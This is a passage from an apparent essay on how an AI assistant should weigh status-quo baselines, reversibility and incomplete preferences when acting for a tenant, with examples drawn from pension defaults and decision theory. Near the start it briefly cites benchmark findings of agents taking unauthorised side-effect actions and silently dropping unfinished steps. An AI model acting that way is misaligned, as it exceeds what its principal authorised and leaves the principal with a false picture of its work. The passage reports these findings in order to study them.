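Other recent work looks at whether an action can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) gives a tool call a score of zero if its effects are irreversible and an intermediate score if something can partly compensate for them. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five classes of reversibility. They also tested ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file after another person had worked on it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the starting state exactly but erased the other person's work. Merging the versions kept that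 work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped. This is the same interference problem as in the sushi restaurant example, because an agent that measures from the starting state counts other people's later changes as damage.

*From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) notes that attainable utility preservation protects a single agent's options, and proposes research on protecting a supervisor's ability to intervene in a whole group of agents. A similar correction applies to the tenant's assistant, because the options that matter are the tenant's, not the assistant's. A two-year lease on S closes off more of the tenant's options than a monthly one.

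One can also judge side effects without a baseline, by asking whether the principal authorised them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this with 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Across eleven models, 15.2 percent of runs included an unauthorised action with side effects, such as writing to the wrong record. This rose to 38.8 percent for tasks with a built-in ambiguity, which are the closest to cases where the principal's preferences do not settle the choice. An assistant that moved the tenant to A without permission would violate this standard, but one that let the lease on S run out might not, because that involves no action.

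Checking afterwards is not yet a good substitute for getting the baseline right. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), AI judges reviewed records of agents using computers, and the best judge correctly labelled only 24.1 percent of the bad side effects, compared with 77.7 percent of critical mistakes. It may have detected some of the other side effects but labelled them as something else.

### Tasks already under way

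Suppose the assistant is moving the tenant from S to C, which is better at every weight. On Monday it gives notice on S. On Tuesday, before it has signed the lease for C, the landlord there raises the rent, and C's score for cheapness falls from 7 to 4. C now leads S by 0.4 points at w = 0.3 and trails it by 0.4 at w = 0.7, so the two are unranked.

Stopping here would be the worst choice, since the tenant would lose S and have no replacement. But if the baseline is what happens when the assistant does nothing from now on, the rule allows it to sign for C, because C is better than no home. The assistant would then have moved the tenant to a flat it would never have given notice for. If the baseline is instead the state when the task began, the rule does not allow C, and the assistant should try to withdraw the notice.

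So the starting state is a good baseline for a single task that has gone wrong, though a bad one for a year of housing decisions. The assistant still has to allow for what other people have done in the meantime. If S's landlord has already promised the flat to someone else, getting it back would undo that person's plans. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) sets the same requirement for agents that share files and databases, where cancelling one agent's work must not undo another's. The paper leaves open when a system should restore the earlier state and when it should let an agent repair its half-finished work.

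An agent often can't return things to how they were. *Revisable by Design* (2026) observes that an agent can always discard part of its own context, but can only partly reverse what it has done in the world. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that pays a customer's refund, after which the confirmation email fails. The agent can't take the refund back, so it should send the confirmation another way, such as by text message. Some systems drop the remaining step without reporting it. *SHIELDA* (2025), a catalogue of agent failures, includes stopping too early, and recommends that an agent unsure whether it has finished keep the task open or refer it to a supervisor.

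The interruption may come from the principal. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions or failed to make the site match what the user now wanted. If the tenant calls off the move on Tuesday and the assistant merely stops, it has done what the tenant literally asked, but the notice it sent on Monday is still in effect.

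It is better to order the steps so that stopping partway never does so much harm. If the assistant had signed for C before giving notice on S, the change in C's rent would have come too late to matter. This order means paying for two flats for a few weeks. That expense should be included in C's score, and C's lead of at least 1.3 points leaves some room for it. When no such order exists, the assistant should treat the first irreversible step as the decision and apply the inertia rule to the whole plan at that step.

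### Which baseline for which job

Turner and colleagues remark that each baseline assumes something about how the world came to suit the agent's users. The starting-state baseline assumes things were already arranged well when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline assumes the processes under way would arrange them well. The stepwise baseline assumes those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. Which assumption fits an assistant depends on who is looking after things.

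If the assistant has taken over something that needs regular upkeep, such as a home, an insurance policy or a set of subscriptions, the baseline should be the principal's standing plan. If the assistant knows of no plan, the present state is the natural substitute, and the assistant should do whatever is needed to maintain it, because the principal has stopped looking after these things now that the assistant does.

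For an errand, the best baseline is instead what would have happened without the assistant. A tenant who only asks it to book a removal van is still looking after everything else. If the assistant notices that the lease is about to expire, it should tell the tenant but not sign a renewal. Once an errand is partly done, the assistant should decide whether to finish or go back by comparing each outcome with how things stood when the errand began.

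The assistant always needs to know what will happen if it does nothing from now on, even though that outcome is a suitable baseline for few jobs. Knowing it lets the assistant work out which choices have a deadline, and so how long it can wait for an answer.

Many delegations don't fit neatly into one of these kinds, and the principal may never have thought about which baseline they want. The assistant can't use inertia to choose the baseline, because it needs a baseline to apply that rule. But it can use unanimity again by looking for an action that every plausible baseline allows. In the lease example, all five baselines allow renewing S and only three allow moving to A, so the assistant can renew S without deciding which baseline is right.

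This doesn't help with the storage unit, where preserving the present state means renewing the contract but doing nothing means letting it lapse. Here the assistant needs a general instruction about things that are about to run out. The tenant could give one in a sentence, but if they never do, the developer's choice of baseline will determine whether the tenant keeps the unit.

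## Whose status quo is kept, and does it deserve to be?

An assistant that renews the rental of the storage unit because the tenant already has one is relying on the decision of whoever first rented it. Usually that was the tenant, which suggests a new defence of leaving things as they are. People arrange their affairs to suit themselves, so their current arrangements are evidence of what they want.

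### What an unbroken vase shows

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. In one of their test environments, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. The robot considers different things Alice might care about and works out, for each, how likely she was to leave the room as it is now. If θ describes what she cares about and s₀ is the state the robot finds, then:

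p(s₀ | θ) = the total probability, given θ, of all the courses of action by Alice that end in s₀

The robot chooses the θ that is most probable given s₀ and its prior beliefs. It assumes that Alice nearly always does what serves her aims when the stakes are high, and acts almost at random when they are low.

A simpler case shows how strong the evidence can be. Suppose two equally short routes cross the room and the vase stands on one of them. If Alice doesn't care about vases, she picks a route at random each time, and the vase has a 1/32 chance of surviving five crossings. If she does care, it almost certainly survives. A robot that initially thought she was equally likely to care or not should, on finding the vase intact, be about 97 percent sure that she cares.

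The inference can also favour change. In another test, a toy train stops unless someone gives it a new battery. The robot sees that one of the two batteries is gone and the train is running, infers that Alice wants the train to run, and delivers the last battery. When the task reward covered only the door, two methods that penalise change, one of them relative reachability, counted use of the battery as a side effect and let the train stop.

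The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing from finding it intact and broke it. The present state is evidence of someone's preferences only if they could have changed it and had some occasion to.

These were small artificial worlds, and the robot started with a correct model of how they worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later extended the method to simulated robots, which could reproduce a particular skill after seeing a single state.

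Suppose the tenant chose S personally, on a day when A was also available. If the tenant has an exact weight that the assistant doesn't know, this choice suggests that the weight is at most 0.4, and at those weights A is never better than S. The evidence then favours S, so the assistant should keep the tenant there without needing the inertia rule. But if the tenant has a gap between A and S, they may just have picked S, and the choice reveals no preference. So the information argument supports keeping S only when the tenant has an exact weight that the assistant doesn't know.

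The assistant must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If it used the tenant's choice of S to work out the range from 0.3 to 0.7, it can't use that choice again to defend staying. It also shouldn't treat the results of its own upkeep as evidence of what the tenant wants. Shah and colleagues point out that the longer a vase has stayed intact, the stronger the evidence that Alice cares about it. An assistant that has renewed the storage unit for five years might reason the same way and grow more confident each year that the tenant wants the unit, even though the tenant has forgotten it exists.

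### Learning from other people's choices

A default can be informative even if the principal had no part in choosing it. Gilboa and Wang (2018), in *Rational Status Quo*, begin with the observation that most people, on most mornings, don't reconsider their jobs or where they live. They ask when such behaviour fits a rational model. In theirs, a person has several theories, one of which (t₀) is that the status quo is best. Each theory t gives a probability t(c) to each type of case c, and I(c) is the number of such cases the person has come across. The person stays with the status quo if, for every rival theory t:

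∏ t₀(c)^I(c) ≥ ∏ t(c)^I(c)

That is, they stay as long as no other theory explains the evidence better.

For example, a new employee is deciding whether to keep the default pension contribution. The employee expects 70 percent of similar colleagues to have chosen the default if it is best for people like them, and 40 percent if it is not. Of ten such colleagues, six chose it. The probability of those ten choices is about 0.00095 if the default is best and 0.00053 if it is not, so the employee keeps it. If only five had chosen it, the probabilities would be 0.00041 and 0.00080, and the employee would switch.

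Most employees can't see what their colleagues chose, but Gilboa and Wang suggest that an employee might reasonably assume a well-meaning administrator has made the most common choice the default. They add that this reasoning would be unwarranted if the other people hadn't thought much about their choice or had merely followed their colleagues. An assistant that knows little about its principal could reason the same way, subject to the same caveat.

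### A default that few people had chosen

In April 1998, a large American company began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k) plan, a workplace retirement account. Until then, employees had to sign up and choose how much to save and in which funds. The company now put 3 percent of new employees' pay into a low-risk money market fund, though they could change this or opt out at any time.

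Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared people hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after it, when each group had worked there for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37 percent in the earlier group and 86 percent in the later one. In the later group, 61 percent had both the default rate and the default fund, compared with about 1 percent of earlier employees. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4 to 4.4 percent of pay. Much of the fall came from people who would otherwise have saved nothing, but about 12 percent of the later group seem to have stayed at the default 3 percent when they would otherwise have chosen a different rate.

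The default was therefore a poor guide to what most people would choose. Among earlier employees who saved, the most common contribution rate was 6 percent, and about 70 percent of their contributions went into shares. Yet Madrian and Shea think some employees kept the default because they took it as investment advice, as well as out of inertia. Those employees made the inference that Gilboa and Wang describe, but it was wrong at this company.

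The earlier employees' choices don't reliably show what they preferred either, because saving nothing had been the default for them. An assistant that followed the inertia rule would keep someone hired on 31 March at zero and a similar colleague hired on 1 April at 3 percent. The difference would come from a decision by the company's benefits department.

People move away from defaults slowly. *For Better or For Worse*, which covers three firms with automatic enrolment, found that about 80 percent of participants initially accepted both the default rate and the default fund, and half still did after three years. *Smaller than We Thought* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that automatic enrolment raises saving by only 0.6 percent of income in the long run, partly because people change jobs and withdraw the money. The early figures therefore exaggerate a default's effect on savings.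 But an assistant could make a default last longer if someone who would have reviewed the account in the third year now leaves that to the assistant.

An assistant that leaves things as they are would also preserve the employer's choice more often for poorer principals. Madrian and Shea found that 74 percent of new employees earning under $20,000 had the exact default, compared with 30 percent of those earning $70,000 to $79,000. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* suggests that low-paid employees may find it psychologically harder to make an active decision.

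Asking people whether they like what they have doesn't fully solve the problem. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with more reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred what they had, and 5.7 percent preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with less reliable service, 58.3 percent preferred what they had, and 5.8 percent preferred the more reliable service. A household's service presumably depended more on its location than on its members' preferences, yet most customers in both groups favoured the service they had.

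An assistant should find out who set up an arrangement, and whether the principal ever had a realistic chance to change it, before treating it as evidence of what the principal wants. A contribution rate that an employee changed last year is much better evidence than one that nobody has touched since the employee was hired.

### Is leaving things alone neutral?

A developer might still favour inertia because it seems to keep the assistant from taking sides. Sunstein's *The Partial Constitution* criticises a similar idea in American law, which he calls status quo neutrality. According to Bennett's 1994 review of the book, *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, Sunstein means that courts treat the existing distribution of property, income and legal rights as a baseline, so that leaving it alone looks neutral and changing it looks partisan. Sunstein objects that the law created those rights, and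 that a government needs reasons to keep them just as it needs reasons to change them.

He had earlier used this idea to explain why the Supreme Court struck down minimum-wage and maximum-hours laws in the early twentieth century. On his account, the judges treated the common law as part of nature and government inaction as the baseline. *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, by David Bernstein, examines whether the history supports this. Whether or not the judges made this mistake, an assistant could make it by treating an automatic renewal or a 3 percent default as natural when a company wrote it into a contract or a plan.

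Sunstein doesn't think existing rights should always be open to revision. Bennett quotes him defending property protection on the grounds that it lets people plan and invest, and makes them less dependent on the whims of the state. Bennett finds this hard to reconcile with the demand for reasons. If officials had to weigh every holding afresh, people would lose the stability that was supposed to justify protecting property.

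The tenant also benefits from stability, because planning is easier if the assistant won't rearrange things whenever it finds an unranked alternative. That is a good reason for a general policy of leaving things alone, and it meets Sunstein's demand because it is a reason the tenant has. But it doesn't imply that any particular arrangement is good, and the assistant can still mention that the employer chose the 3 percent.

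### Reversing the question

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for bias towards the status quo. It applies when someone thinks that changing some quantity in either direction would make things worse. That person should explain why the current value is better than the values on both sides of it, since this is true of only a few values of any quantity. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

Suppose the assistant refuses to raise an employee's pension contribution from 3 percent to 4, saying that 4 would be worse. It also says that 2 percent would be worse. It has to explain why 3 is better than either, and the fact that the employer set it at 3 does not explain that.

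But an assistant can follow the inertia rule without claiming that either change would be worse. Suppose the best rate is somewhere between 2 and 9 percent, depending on which admissible weighting is used, and that under each weighting a rate is worse the further it is from the best one. Raising the contribution from 3 to 4 percent is worse if the best rate is 2, and lowering it to 2 is worse if the best rate is 9. The rule blocks both changes without implying that 3 is best. It would also block small changes in either direction from 5 or 8 percent. If the employer had set the default at 1 percent, the rule would allow a rise to 2, which is better under every weighting.

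So the reversal test counts against an assistant that tells the employee 3 percent suits them, but not against one that says it has no grounds for a change. The second assistant tells the employee very little, though, because it would say the same about most other rates.

Bostrom and Ord consider several replies to their test, including that evolution has already adjusted some quantities well, such as the size of the heart relative to the body. This resembles the information argument and has similar limits. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors when food was scarce but harms people now, and evolution favours reproduction, which isn't the same as happiness. Similarly, a tenant may have arranged things to suit a job they have since left, and an employer may have chosen a default for its own convenience.

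In their double reversal test, a poison in the water supply will slightly reduce everyone's intelligence, and a safe gene therapy would exactly offset the loss. Surely people should use the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its original level unless someone intervenes. Adding more poison to prevent this would be absurd. So higher intelligence seems to be an improvement, which suggests that the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison.

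The same steps can be applied to an assistant that manages the tenant's calendar:

1. The tenant has two free evenings a week and spends another on a residents' committee. Nothing the assistant knows settles whether a third free evening is worth leaving the committee for, so it changes nothing. It would also refuse a new commitment that left only one evening free.
2. A late shift takes one of the free evenings for six months. The assistant resigns the tenant's seat on the committee, which keeps the number at two.
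3. The shift ends, and the tenant will have three free evenings unless the assistant finds them another committee. It doesn't.

If the assistant was right to do nothing at step 3 because three free evenings are better than two, it should have resigned the seat at step 1. Bostrom and Ord explain that the test combines two ideas of the status quo, as the present level and as what happens if nobody intervenes. The assistant used the first at step 2 and the second at step 3. The tenant ended up with three free evenings and no committee, an outcome the assistant would not have reached by applying either idea throughout.

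The argument works only if joining another committee would be worse than having the evening free. If the tenant has a gap between the two, doing nothing at step 3 is merely permissible, and nothing follows about step 1. The question is still worth asking the tenant, because someone who is appalled at the thought of another committee probably had a preference all along that the assistant didn't know about.

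### Good reasons for keeping what exists

Changing things takes money and effort, which can justify keeping something that isn't the best available. Bostrom and Ord suggest, for example, that the United States might be right not to adopt the metric system, even though few people doubt that it is better. They also imagine making everyone four inches taller, which would bring no obvious benefit and would cause problems with clothes, buildings and vehicles.

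They warn that such costs are easy to exaggerate, because people bear them once while the benefits may be permanent. If a van costs the tenant £500, that is about £8 a month over a five-year stay, but £250 a month over two months. The cost is a good reason not to move for a short stay, but it only lowers the new flat's score and doesn't support staying put for its own sake.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that when something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep that particular thing, beyond any reason to have as much value in the world as possible. On his view, we shouldn't destroy a fine old building just to replace it with a slightly better one, though a large enough improvement could justify the loss. He also recognised that people value some things because of their own connection to them. But he was an egalitarian, and he did not mean his argument to protect injustice.

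This might apply to a tenant who has lived in S for ten years and planted the garden. An assistant that scores flats only on rent and commute will miss the tenant's attachment to S. The tenant might refuse both A and the slightly better A-plus, which looks like a gap in their preferences but may be a preference for keeping this particular home.

Cohen's argument therefore gives the assistant a reason to find out what the tenant is attached to, but not to keep everything as it is. Hardly anyone is attached to a 3 percent contribution to a money market fund, and the employee would lose nothing of the kind Cohen had in mind if it changed.

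### Who holds the veto?

When several people share an assistant, requiring unanimity for a change lets any one of them block it, and that person may benefit from the current arrangement. With a single principal, by contrast, the block comes from one possible weighting of that person's own preferences, and nobody gains by using that weighting.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo share a flat and split the £1,500 rent equally. Ada has the largest room because she arrived first. The table shows how many pounds a month each flatmate would gain or lose from three possible changes, and whether each change would go ahead under three rules. Under the compensation rule, a change goes ahead only if the people who gain pay the people who lose enough that nobody is worse off and somebody is better off.

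| Change | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Total | Unanimity | Majority | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set rent by room size | −100 | +50 | +50 | 0 | No | Yes | No |
| Move nearer to Ben's and Cleo's jobs | −40 | +60 | +50 | +70 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hold band practice in the flat | −100 | +10 | +10 | −80 | No | Yes | No |

Ada can block all three changes under unanimity and none of them under majority rule. Majority rule lets Ben and Cleo hold band practice, which gains them £10 each and costs Ada £100. Requiring them to compensate Ada would prevent this, because their combined gain of £20 can't cover her loss, but it would still allow the move. If Ben pays Ada £25 a month and Cleo pays her £20, all three can agree to the move, because Ada gains £5 overall, Ben £35 and Cleo £30.

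Compensating Ada can't change how they split the rent, because Ben and Cleo would have to pay her back everything they gained. It also treats her low rent as hers to sell, when the dispute is about whether she should have it. If they had set the rent by room size from the beginning, Ben and Cleo would be the ones blocking a change to equal shares. This is a small example of Sunstein's objection, since requiring either unanimity or compensation protects whichever split came first.

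The veto also gives Ada bargaining power. The move costs her £40 a month, but it is worth £110 to Ben and Cleo together, so she could hold out for nearly £110.

Gaps in preferences make agreement even harder. Suppose Ada can't put an exact price on the move, and her loss is anywhere from £20 to £150 depending on how her concerns are weighted. To cover her loss on every weighting, Ben and Cleo would have to pay her £150, which is more than the move is worth to them. Each additional flatmate would add more weightings that could block the move.

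Extending the veto to everyone a change affects would be worse. When the tenant moves from S to C, the landlord of S loses a tenant. If the landlord had to approve the move, they could keep the tenant in S even though C is better for the tenant at every weight. The assistant should make sure the landlord gets the notice and any rent they are owed, but it doesn't need their approval.

In the shared flat, the assistant would be taking sides if it chose the decision rule, because unanimity favours Ada and majority rule favours Ben and Cleo. If the three have already agreed on a way to make decisions, the assistant should follow it. Otherwise it should put the proposal to all of them and set a date for deciding, because Ada saves £100 a month while the rent stays as it is.

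## When does the rule stop the assistant from being useful?

The rule can also leave a tenant who lives alone stuck with things as they are. Any admissible weighting of the tenant's aims can block a change, much as Ada could, so the rule allows fewer changes as the range of weightings widens or the tenant has more aims.

### How many changes get through

Suppose possible changes to the tenant's housing arrive at random. We can represent each one as an arrow, with x for the change in cheapness and y for the change in commute. At weight w, the change is an improvement if wx + (1 − w)y > 0. This holds for half of all directions, those within 90 degrees of the arrow (w, 1 − w). That arrow lies 66.8 degrees from the cheapness axis at w = 0.3 and 23.2 degrees from it at w = 0.7, a difference of 43.6 degrees. The directions that are improvements at both weights therefore span 180 − 43.6 = 136.4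 degrees.

If every direction is equally likely, 38 percent of changes fall in that arc and are better at every admissible weight. Another 38 percent point the opposite way and are worse at every admissible weight, and the remaining 24 percent are unranked. If every weight from 0 to 1 is admissible, the two arrows are 90 degrees apart. The rule then allows only the 25 percent of changes that improve both scores, and 50 percent are unranked.

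The rule allows far fewer changes as the number of criteria grows. If k independent criteria must all agree, and each favours a change half the time, the chance that they all favour it is 2⁻ᵏ. That is about 3 percent for five criteria and 0.1 percent for ten. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) gives the equivalent result for engineering problems. With m objectives, the chance that one of two random solutions beats the other on all of them is 1/2^(m−1), which is twice 2⁻ᵐ because either solution could be the better one.

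Many unranked changes would have made little difference overall, so the share of changes approved does not measure how much improvement is lost under the rule. The last column estimates that loss by comparing the inertia rule with an assistant that weights all criteria equally and accepts any change that raises the total. It shows the average improvement per offer under the rule as a share of what that assistant achieves. The estimate assumes that changes in different criteria are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, which also makes every direction of change equally likely.

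| What must agree | Approved | Unranked | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two criteria, weights 0.3 to 0.7 | 38% | 24% | 93% |
| Two criteria, weights 0 to 1 | 25% | 50% | 71% |
| Five criteria, all weights | 3% | 94% | 14% |
| Ten criteria, all weights | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.6% |

Leaving things as they are therefore makes the tenant only slightly worse off on average when there are two criteria and a moderate range of weights, but it makes the assistant practically useless when there are ten criteria and no limits on the weights.

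Searching helps, because the assistant needs only one approved flat. If S is average on all five criteria and the assistant looks at 100 flats, it has about a 96 percent chance of finding one that is better on every criterion. With ten criteria, the chance is about 9 percent. The chances are lower in real markets, because landlords charge more for a good location, so most offers improve either the location or the rent and worsen the other.

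Tests of AI models can hide the problem by using few completions. In the test by Li and colleagues, an option has to be acceptable under only two, but ten options with no known comparisons between them can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways.

### Two sealed envelopes

So far the assistant has known exactly what each flat is like. When it doesn't, the rule's effect depends on how the assistant compares uncertain options.

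The philosopher Caspar Hare raised the problem. In this version, a letting agent tosses a coin to decide which of two envelopes gets the lease for flat A and which gets the lease for flat B, then seals them. The agent then attaches a bonus to the left envelope that adds 0.2 to both scores of whichever flat is inside. The tenant holds the right envelope and may swap.

If A is on the left, the choice is between A-plus and B, which are unranked. If B is on the left, the choice is between an improved B and A. The improved B leads A by 5.2 − 10w, which ranges from 2.2 to −1.8 depending on w, so these are also unranked. An assistant that compares the envelopes separately in each case finds none in which swapping gives the tenant a better flat, so it keeps the right-hand envelope.

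An assistant that compares expected scores, however, swaps. A scores 3 + 5w and B scores 8 − 5w, so an even chance of each is worth 5.5 whatever w is. The left envelope is worth 5.7, which is 0.2 better at every weight. Bewley's own formula compares expected values, so an assistant that follows his rule can swap too.

*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) sets out two ways to extend decision theory to such cases. Under prospectism, an option is permissible only if it has the highest expected value under at least one completion of the person's preferences. Every completion ranks A-plus above A and the improved B above B, and therefore favours the left envelope, so the tenant must take it. Under deferentialism, the tenant may take either envelope, because they would have no preference if they could see inside, and they may defer to what they would think if they knew more.

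Hare leaned towards prospectism. One of his arguments was that the bonus is a reason to take the left envelope, and nothing the tenant knows is a reason to take the right one instead. Another compared the case with a single envelope that holds A or B, which the tenant can take with or without the bonus. The tenant should obviously take the bonus. On this argument, they should therefore take the left envelope, because it offers the same chances of the same flats as the single envelope with the bonus, while the right one offers the same chances as the single envelope without it.

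### Should the tenant take the bonus?

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, side against prospectism. They hold that an option is always permissible if, however things turn out, its result is no worse than the alternative's. They also show that counting reasons one at a time can mislead. In their example, a charity offers a choice of two boxes to someone whose house has burnt down. A coin toss decided which box got a voucher for suits and which got a voucher for casual clothes. The right box also contains a dollar, and if the coin landed heads, each box contains a suit as well. The person wants a suit together with the casual voucher far more than anything else, and only the left box can contain that pair. Yet considered separately, a chance of each voucher and a chance of a suit are reasons to take either box, so the only difference counted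 is the dollar, which favours the right box.

The example damages Hare's first argument but not the comparison of expected scores, which would also favour the left box. Bales and colleagues also object that prospectism requires taking the bonus only when the odds are close to even. In the tenant's case, the left envelope is better at every weight only if the chance that it contains A is between 45 and 55 percent. But this restriction seems right, because if the left envelope almost certainly contains A, the tenant is nearly back to choosing between A-plus and B.

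Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, imagines a donor who cannot rank a meals programme against an arts programme. One programme's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. If the donor goes east, they can also give a lift to a traveller with a heavy suitcase. Going east has the higher expected value on every way of valuing the outcomes, but the donor knows that it will not lead to a better result than going west. Schoenfield thinks a theory that requires going east has an "expected-value fetish", because it requires the donor to pursue higher expected value even though they care about expected value only as a means to good results.

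Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that better-informed people are not always a guide to what we should think now. Suppose both envelopes contain A and a coin decides which gets the bonus. The tenant knows they would not be indifferent if they knew which envelope had the bonus, but they should be indifferent now. As for results, the tenant cares about rent and travel, and in the original case the left envelope is better on both by an average of 0.2.

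Francis and Gustafsson also offer a direct argument. Suppose the agent had swapped the flats in the right envelope, so that it held A whenever the left one did. The left envelope would then be better however the coin landed. So the tenant should want the left envelope, unless they mind which side of the coin brings them which flat. Nobody minds which side brings which outcome when one outcome is better in every respect, as when the outcomes are an apple and some poison, or an orange and some poison. Francis and Gustafsson prove that if someone doesn't mind in those two cases, consistency requires them not to mind with the apple and the orange either. The proof assumes that preferences are transitive and that people can ignore any state in which two gambles have the same result.

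*Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* presents a harder case for prospectism, in which an option has the higher expected value on every completion although it is never better than the alternative and is sometimes worse. Suppose that one time in ten the agent puts C in both envelopes, with no bonus on the left and an extra 0.5 on the right. The left envelope still has the higher expected value at every weight, by 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.13. Yet the tenant would never prefer what is in the left envelope, and would prefer what is in the right one when both contain C.

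It is tempting to require the assistant to choose the option that is never worse and sometimes better. Francis and Gustafsson show that such a requirement leads in a circle:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First envelope | A-plus | B | A |
| Second envelope | A | A-plus | B |
| Third envelope | B | A | A-plus |

The first envelope beats the second in state 1 and is unranked against it in the other states. In the same way, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. If the states are equally likely, all three envelopes offer the same chances of the same flats, but an assistant that followed the requirement would keep swapping one for another.

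An assistant can act well here without settling the dispute. Deferentialism permits the tenant to take either envelope, so taking the left one is acceptable on both of Hare's positions. Schoenfield herself sees no reason to refuse the bonus unless the person knows that neither outcome is better and that they aren't equal. An assistant that knows only a range of weights can rarely know that, because the tenant may have an exact weight. It should therefore compare expected scores.

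### Approving a policy in advance

The tenant lives in S, A and B are both on the market, and the inertia rule forbids a move to either. But a coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 5.5 at every weight, and S scores 5.0. If the rule compares expected scores, it therefore permits giving notice on S and choosing the new flat by coin toss.

In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) discusses a gamble of this kind. Mira wins four matchsticks and loses two marbles if a coin lands heads, and wins four marbles and loses two matchsticks if it lands tails. On average she gains one of each, but she prefers neither result to what she has. Lederman's first reaction is that it would be "baseless, and bizarre" for her to want the gamble if she has no taste for coin tosses. The principle behind this reaction, which he calls Negative Dominance, is that a person should prefer one gamble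 to another only if they prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. He shows that this principle conflicts with standard assumptions about how people should value gambles.

Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. They imagine a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday, and a mystery job that is equally likely to offer $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5. On average, the mystery job offers $150,000 and 30 days. Someone could reasonably prefer the first job to the mystery job without preferring it to either package the mystery job might offer.

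The same conflict arises when an assistant serves several people. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) compare two lotteries over the lives of two people. In terms of flats, the first lottery gives one tenant A and the other B, and a coin toss determines who gets which. The second gives both tenants A-plus on heads and both B on tails. Each tenant has better chances in the second, but none of its results is better overall than any result of the first. Tarsney and colleagues treat this as an argument against gaps. They think anyone who still believes in gaps would most naturally give up Negative Dominance.

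Even so, tossing a coin is not enough. Once the coin has landed on A, the assistant is comparing A with S again, and under the rule it stays with S. It benefits from the toss only if it commits to the result beforehand, just as it would have had to commit to a plan to follow the chain to A-plus.

The gain is also only an average. A single toss is certain to leave the tenant worse off on either rent or commute. If the assistant made 100 small choices with the same structure, the chance of ending up worse off on one of the two would be about 3.5 percent. Approving a policy in advance therefore suits groceries and train tickets much better than homes. The gain depends on the mix of offers too. Accepting every offer beats refusing them all at every weighting of rent against commute only if between a quarter and three quarters of the offers resemble A and the rest resemble B. If nearly all of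 them are cheap and remote, the policy keeps moving the tenant further from work.

Under this remedy, the tenant could end up worse off at some admissible weights. The tenant is the right person to accept that risk, and can do so once for a whole class of choices.

### Ignoring small stakes or a few objections

A simpler remedy is to let the assistant pick whenever the options' scores differ by less than some threshold, say 0.1, at every admissible weight. Suppose the landlord of S offers a little off the rent if the tenant gives up a space in the bicycle store. Accepting would add 0.2 to cheapness and take 0.2 from commute. The score would change by 0.4w − 0.2, which is at most 0.08 either way, so the assistant may accept. But twenty concessions of that size could lower the score by 1.6 points, and a landlord who knew the threshold could divide one large change into small ones that each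 passed.

The assistant can prevent this by applying the threshold to the running total instead of to each choice. It then gives up a fixed amount of protection so that it can ignore trivial matters, which seems reasonable. Someone still has to set the threshold, and it only makes sense if the scores measure how much something matters to the tenant.

Under a near-unanimity rule, the assistant would accept a change that most weightings favour. A beats S at every weight above 0.4, which is 75 percent of the range from 0.3 to 0.7. But the assistant could just as well count exchange rates. The admissible rates run from 0.43 to 2.33 points of cheapness for a point of commute, and A is better at rates below 1.5, which make up 56 percent of that range. A two-thirds rule would therefore move the tenant if the assistant counted weights but not if it counted exchange rates, although both ranges describe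 the same preferences.

Requiring only near-unanimity also helps little. If nine of ten independent criteria are enough, the share of changes the assistant approves rises only from 0.1 to 1.1 percent, and the tenant loses the protection against a bad series of changes. Suppose each of ten changes raises nine criteria by one point and lowers the remaining one by ten, with a different criterion falling each time. The assistant accepts all ten changes, and the tenant ends up one point lower on every criterion.

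Hill's work on confidence suggests a better version of the rule. In *Deferral, incomplete preferences and confidence*, Hill proposes that a person should defer a decision only when their confidence in the relevant beliefs doesn't match the stakes. Hill (2022) represents degrees of confidence by nested sets of probabilities, and fewer judgements hold as the set that has to agree gets larger. An assistant could use nested ranges of weights in the same way. For a month's sublet, it might use only weights from 0.45 to 0.55, which would approve about 47 percent of random changes and leave 6 percent unranked. For a five-year lease, it would use the full range.

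The smallest set lies inside all the others, so every change the assistant accepts is an improvement at the weights in that set, and no series of changes can leave the tenant worse off by those weights. A tenant whose true weight is 0.7 could still end up worse off from the small decisions. The smallest set must also be based on something the tenant has said or done, not just on the developer's guess.

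### Trying things that can be undone

Strict inertia rules out even experiments that risk little. Suppose the tenant could try A for a month and then return to S, losing 0.1 points in total. If their weight turns out to be 0.7, they will stay in A and gain 1.4 points after subtracting that loss. If it turns out to be 0.3, they will go back and lose 0.1, and this small loss at one end of the range is enough to block the trial.

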